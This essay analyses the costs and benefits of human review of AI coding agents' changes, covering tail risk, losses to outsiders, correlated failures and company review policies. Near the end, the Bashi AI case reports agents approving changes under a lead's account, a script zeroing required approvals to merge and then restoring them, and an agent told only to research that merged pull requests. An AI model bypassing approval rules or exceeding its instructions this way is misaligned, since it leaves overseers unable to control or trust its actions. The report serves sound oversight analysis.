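Loss limits also fail sometimes, but they are still useful. If the tenfold limit fails one time in ten, it removes 486 minutes of expected loss per change instead of 540. A backup can't undo a leak of customers' medical records, so limiting that kind of loss requires restricting access, for example by letting each agent read only the records its task needs. Such restrictions slow agents down and take work to maintain, so they are most useful around the few systems where a single error could be ruinous.

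### Expected cost and worst cases

Minimising expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing a million hours the same as a certain loss of 10,000 hours. A company that could survive losing 10,000 hours but not a million has reason to weigh the two differently, which is why banks and insurers measure worst-case losses as well as expected losses.

The simplest measure is value at risk, the loss that a company will exceed in only a given share of periods, such as 1% of months. It can completely fail to reflect a possible disaster. The example team has a 0.995% chance of a million-hour loss in any month. Because that chance is below 1%, the team's monthly value at risk at the 99% level would be the same if the disaster were impossible.

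Conditional value at risk is the average loss across the worst cases, including the most extreme ones. The rare loss averages 200,000 hours over the worst 5% of months, compared with 10,000 over all months. Limiting the loss to a tenth of its size reduces the worst-month average to 20,000 hours.

Suppose the team planned entirely for its worst 5% of months and reviewers could find all the dangerous errors. The team would count the rare loss as 12,000 minutes per change instead of 600. The best review time would rise from 59 minutes to about 100, which is less than double, but the value of a loss limit that removes nine-tenths of the loss would rise twentyfold. For a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1, the average loss in those worst months (the conditional value at risk) is also infinite, so the team would still need to know the largest possible loss.

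Economists have argued about how far to take such reasoning. In a 2009 paper on climate change, Martin Weitzman presented what he called the dismal theorem. If people have only limited data on how bad a catastrophe could be, their uncertainty gives the distribution of possible losses a heavy tail. If each further loss also hurts more as people get poorer, without any upper limit, the expected harm can be infinite. By cost-benefit analysis, it would then be worth giving up almost anything today for a slightly lower chance of catastrophe.

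William Nordhaus objected that the result holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how much people value their last bit of income. Taken literally, those assumptions imply that society should pay almost any price to avoid a tiny chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck argued that if there is a limit to how much a further loss can hurt, a heavy tail does not by itself justify more precaution than a thin one. Weitzman accepted that such a limit removes the infinity, but pointed out that the recommended spending then depends heavily on where the limit is set.

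A much older puzzle, the St Petersburg paradox, has a similar structure. As Chen and Wang describe it, a lottery pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected payout is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. If the operator has only about a million dollars (2²⁰), the expected payout is $21, which is close to what people say they would pay.

The critics' point is more useful to a software team, because the team's losses have a limit. But Weitzman's reply also applies, because the capped averages depend heavily on where that limit is. A team that doesn't know whether its worst loss would be a thousand hours or a million hours gains more from finding out, and from lowering that loss if possible, than from refining its estimate of the agent's error rate.

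### Losses that fall on outsiders

A company can lose no more than it is worth, so other people bear any harm beyond that. Suppose the example team's company is worth 100,000 hours of work. If an error does a million hours of harm, the company goes bankrupt and other people bear the remaining 900,000 hours. The company's expected loss from such errors is then 60 minutes per change, out of a total expected loss of 600. If reviewers can find all of these errors, a 40-minute review is best for the company, but a 59-minute review is best for society as a whole. The shorter review saves the company time but leaves society about 325 hours a month worse off.

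The effect on loss limits is worse. Bankruptcy already caps the company's loss at 100,000 hours, so the company has no financial reason to add a technical limit at the same level. If reviewers can find only half of the dangerous errors, that limit would save everyone combined more than 4,700 hours a month.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the same problem across the economy. As agents produce more than people can check, it becomes rational for each firm to deploy unchecked work, because the firm keeps the gains while others share the risk. The paper proposes liability rules that make firms bear rare, very large losses. However, a bankrupt firm cannot pay damages, so liability works best if firms must also carry insurance. Lower premiums for firms with separate backups would give firms the incentive they now lack to keep them.

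*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every firm. Each firm treats that likelihood as fixed because its own agents hardly affect it. As a result, firms in the basic model can invest too much in AI.

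In Pinter's model, more checking doesn't necessarily help, because when every firm spends more on it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity. But people can end up better off if firms jointly move a little spending from AI capacity to checking. In a version with two industries, one of them can instead have too little AI. Pinter took plausible inputs from leading AI models, whose central estimates implied little diversion and little extra risk for now. Because the argument is theoretical and its inputs are guesses, it supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

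### When many agents fail together

Suppose 1,000 companies each face the example team's risk, an 11% chance a year of a million-hour loss. If their failures are independent, about 113 companies suffer the loss each year, and an insurer can plan for that. If they all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, no company suffers the loss in most years, but all 1,000 do in about one year in nine. The expected loss is the same, but few insurers could pay that many claims at once. Lopez and Nkameni make this point about cloud providers, where a large outage removes the independence that insurance relies on.

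Agents within one team can also fail together, because they often run on the same model and build on one another's code. Clustered errors make bad months much worse without changing the average. If the example team's 50 monthly defects occur independently, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 7, and a month with 70 is rare. If the defects come in groups of ten that share a cause, the standard deviation is about 22, and months with 70 or more are common. A reviewer who finds an error that could be part of a pattern should therefore search for others like it before returning to the queue.

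Safeguards can share causes of failure too. Butler and Finelli analyzed a system in which three separately written programs vote on each result, and each program is wrong once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. We can't find the true chance by experiment, because showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails.

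Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Human reviewers, AI reviewers and tests likewise tend to miss the same errors, so adding more of them protects less against a disaster than you would expect from their separate miss rates.

A loss limit adds more protection when it does not depend on anyone recognising the error. If an agent lacks the permission a harmful command needs, the command fails whether or not a reviewer would have understood it. But the limit must also keep working when the event it protects against happens. For example, when a data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers found that their backups had been in the same building.

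## How much review companies require, compared with the calculation

Companies' rules on human review range from having a person approve every change to having no one read the code. Any of these rules could be the cheapest for some combination of error rates and losses, so choosing one implies an assumption about those values. Practice can differ from the rule, though, because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

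### How many changes merge without human review

People now look at most of the changes that agents make in public GitHub projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human changes. However, for 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

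Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counts only reviews by people other than a change's author. Of 230 changes by agents that public projects merged in May and June 2026, 44.3% had no such review. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code, but these figures are rough because the 230 changes were split among six agents. If an agent opens a pull request from the developer's own account, the developer counts as the author, so a change that the developer read carefully may still count as unreviewed.

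Neither source covers private code, and much of the data on private code comes from vendors. Treude and Baltes cite Faros AI, which sells analysis of developers' activity. Faros AI studied 22,000 developers, comparing each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and reported a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review. If that means the number of unreviewed pull requests rose, their share may hardly have changed, since pull requests rose by about a third at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. Treude and Baltes add that the figure could rise even with people reviewing everything, if more of the reviewing moved into conversations with agents.

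Engineers and managers report much more review than the public data show. In the LeadDev poll that CodeRabbit sponsored, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, according to Kerner. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The answers are self-reported, and CodeRabbit benefits if human review looks overstretched because it sells an AI reviewer.

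Many companies therefore seem to spread review broadly and thinly. According to the calculation, this is the best approach only for a team that can't tell its risky changes from its safe ones.

### A person approves every change

Human review of a change is worth its time when

q × (1 − a) × D × (c − R) > κ

where a is the share of defects that automated checks catch first, and D is the share that a reviewer could ever find. The table shows how much an escaped defect must add to the team's losses (c − R) before review pays, with a search time of 15 minutes and a ceiling of 60%.

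| Error rate before checks | No AI reviewer | AI reviewer that catches 72% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83 hours | 298 hours |
| 1% | 42 hours | 149 hours |
| 5% | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| 13% | 3 hours | 11 hours |

Requiring a person to review every change minimises cost only if even the safest changes exceed these thresholds. If 1% of those changes contain a defect and an AI reviewer has already checked them, human review is worthwhile only if each escaped defect loses the company about 150 hours more than one caught in review. That is plausible for a bank's ledger or an operating system kernel, but not for the text on a web page. The thresholds are higher if the defects that the AI misses take people longer to find.

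A company that can't sort its changes by how much scrutiny they need has to go by the average. In the LeadDev poll, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The example team's changes have an average error rate of 5%, and the average defect adds 50 hours of losses if it escapes. That loss is above the 30-hour threshold, so the team should review every change, but only for about 8 minutes each. This saves just 40 hours a month compared with relying on the AI reviewer alone.

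Anthropic followed this kind of rule in early 2026. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a team of agents that reviews nearly every pull request at the company. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that these agents comment on pull requests but do not approve them.

That division of labour takes a lot of human time at Anthropic's present volume. According to Anthropic (2026), its engineers and agents merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Eight minutes of human review for each of those 30,000 would take 4,000 hours a day, the full working day of 500 people.

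### Review by risk

By October, the team that develops Claude Code let some changes merge without any human approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the process. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the first one's work. Once the pull request is open, more agents look for bugs and vote on one another's findings. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) points out that billing code, the program that installs updates and the files that control automated tests still get human attention.

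The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It counts the time people spend repairing bad code as well as reviewing, so its aim is close to minimising the cost formula. The main difference is that the team's aim accounts for harm to customers only through the limit on incidents.

Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. Claude also improved during those months, so the figures don't show that reducing human review was harmless. Neither reverts nor incidents would reveal a growing risk of a rare, very large loss until such a loss happened.

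Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports a less favourable trend in *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and incidents rose roughly in proportion. The cost formula predicts a steady escape rate for a team that keeps adjusting its reviews, but the rate would also hold steady if the quality of the code and the reviews had stayed the same.

Skipping review for low-risk changes works only if few dangerous changes are mislabelled as low-risk. If an AI reviewer catches 72% of the defects in both routine and sensitive changes, the basic detection formula gives a threshold for the team with 900 routine and 100 sensitive changes a month. Requiring a ten-minute look at every change labelled routine would lose about 7 minutes on each change that really is routine, but save about 460 minutes on each mislabelled sensitive change. Skipping the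 look therefore saves time overall only if the classifier mislabels fewer than about 13 of the 100 sensitive changes.

This is a demanding standard. In the earlier example of Meta's risk score, a team that read only the riskiest tenth of its changes would not read 40% of the changes that cause incidents. Meta itself skips review much more selectively.

Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes two more safeguards. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where people have to approve its comments, while the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. Once Anthropic trusts the reviewer to approve changes, people check a sample of its approvals, weighted towards the risky ones. They find more errors per hour this way than with a uniform sample, and the team can still estimate the average error rate if it records each change's chance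 of selection.

Clinton estimates that Anthropic's present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The best AI reviewer caught 72% of known open-source bugs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the claude.ai bugs had already got past whatever checks existed at the time, but a team should still assume a catch rate below 72% for the errors that matter most. If the rate is one-third, human review of a change with a 5% error rate is worthwhile once an escaped defect adds about 12 hours of losses, compared with 30 hours at 72%.

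Another objection, from paddo, is that every AI reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes 51 times after Claude had reviewed them, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. Some of the bugs may have been introduced after Claude's review, since code had changed in between, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. The larger comparisons described earlier found little benefit from mixing models, so paddo's results justify testing a second model on one's own code but not assuming it will help.

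Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves more than 19% of its pull requests. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* gives Intercom's revert rates as 0.53% for AI-written backend code and 5.39% for human-written code. If 0.53% were the true error rate, the example team's other figures would justify less than a minute of review, even without an AI reviewer. But many errors never lead to a revert. If the true rate were four times as high, the best review time would be nearly 22 minutes.

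Rewind also repeats Intercom's observation that people had approved every change that caused its past outages. This is weak evidence about the value of human review if people used to approve all changes, since any outage would then have followed a human approval.

CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review. An engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review loses the freedom to skip review until their record improves. This rule is similar to Dodge's sampling plan, but it applies to the person responsible instead of the agent.

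### Nobody reads the code

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to servers and databases, has gone much further. It forbids people to write or review code in its "software factory". Agents test the software against scenarios that the company stores separately from the code, so that the coding agents can't write code just to pass them. The tests use simulated copies of outside services such as Slack.

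This policy would be the cheapest for the example team if automated checks caught more than 83% of defects in an average change, or more than 99.3% in a sensitive one. StrongDM's scenarios may catch more than an AI reviewer does, but there seems to be no published escape rate to show whether they come close to 99.3%. A defect in access-control software could expose many customers at once, so StrongDM's losses per escaped defect are probably high.

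The policy is much easier to defend where losses are small. At an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 72%, human review takes more time than it saves if an escaped defect adds less than 30 hours of losses. Prototypes and many internal tools meet that condition, especially if the agent can't reach anything valuable.

### Senior approval and closed projects

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon's shopping business would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon disputes reports about those incidents.

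A senior engineer's review is worth its higher price if it is quicker or finds defects that others can't. Suppose an hour of senior time costs as much as two ordinary hours. If seniors also find defects twice as fast, their speed offsets the extra cost. If they are no faster but can find 80% of defects instead of 60%, the extra cost is nearly offset, since the example team's monthly total is about 1,720 hours with either kind of reviewer.

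For a sensitive change, however, raising the ceiling from 60% to 80% would prevent up to 690 minutes of later losses, far more than the extra cost of the senior's time. So the reported rule makes economic sense for sensitive changes, but probably not for every AI-assisted change by a junior engineer.

Open-source projects can also refuse changes without reading them, and Treude and Baltes describe several that do. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for. Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code at all. The programming language Rust, which has 1,281 open pull requests, accepts AI-generated changes only to noncritical code, and only if the contributor discloses them and arranges them in advance. GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests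 an outsider can have open, or turn pull requests off.

The calculation supports such restrictions where maintainers have their own agents. An outsider's patch may now save them only the five minutes it takes to describe the task to an agent. If outsiders' patches are wrong twice as often as those from the maintainers' agents, the best review takes about 10 minutes longer, so accepting the patch loses time. These values are plausible. A stranger may also be malicious. But the calculation leaves out the loss of newcomers who would later have become maintainers. Treude and Baltes warn that restrictions may remove the visible activity that projects once relied on to judge newcomers.

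### From approving each step to interrupting

People who use coding agents a lot tend to approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, where a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Some of this may be selection, since people who dislike handing over control may stop using the tool. Users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without asking for approval.

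The shift makes sense for most work. Suppose a permission prompt takes ten seconds to answer, and users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's hired testers did. Requiring approval for every command then saves time only if the average command carries more than about 1.2 minutes of expected harm. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, the dangerous commands would have to average more than 200 hours of harm each. That is conceivable for an agent with access to a live database, but not for one that works on a disposable copy.

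Interrupting takes less attention than approving, but it works only if the user notices the problem in time. An interruption would probably have come too late to stop the nine-second deletion of the PocketOS database.

### Approvals that no person may have made

The cost formula counts only the errors an approval prevents, but companies also need approvals as evidence for auditors. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines how a supplier protects their data. Under one of the criteria, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. A company can show that it meets this criterion by having a second person approve each change, although the criterion does not require this. Clinton says Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", where a rule may require a human reviewer even if the expected losses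 alone would not justify one.

Bashi AI, a London fintech startup with three engineers, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit in the autumn of 2026. Between 3 and 16 October, the team merged 263 changes into its main code, not counting routine updates by a bot. Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

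In 57 of the 71 cases, the change itself carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. The remaining 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but they don't prove that the engineers read the code closely either. One engineer said that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and usually read a good part of the diff.

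Before October, agents had also switched off the approval rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. Written instructions were no more reliable. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

An approval can also omit the reviewer's conditions. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that a problem be fixed first. GitHub recorded both as plain approvals, and both merged without the fix.

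This example covers one small company over a few weeks, and no auditor has yet judged the evidence. But other teams can easily end up in the same position. According to Anthropic's teaching material, GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so requiring one approval does not guarantee that a person approved the change. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code. Even with this tool, the author can count as the one person a rule requires, and if the rule requires nobody, a bot's change can merge without any person seeing it.

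It is also unclear who is accountable for such a change. The LeadDev poll asked about a case where one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% of respondents said the person who requested the change is accountable for how it behaves, and 14% said the person who approved it.

Empty approvals also make the calculation wrong. If nobody had read 27% of the example team's changes, about 17 defects a month would escape instead of 5, even though the team's records showed a human approval for every change. The team would probably underestimate how many defects its reviewers catch when they read the code.

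Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals towards the review requirement, and letting only people change the rules that protect the main code. The agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study period ended, though Manji planned to change this before the audit.

These measures show that a person approved a change, but not that the person read it. If someone on the example team spent two minutes signing off each change, it would take 33 hours a month and find at most about an eighth of the defects. This could still be worthwhile if an important customer insists on a SOC 2 report. The team should then treat the 33 hours as time spent winning that customer, and decide separately which changes need a proper review.
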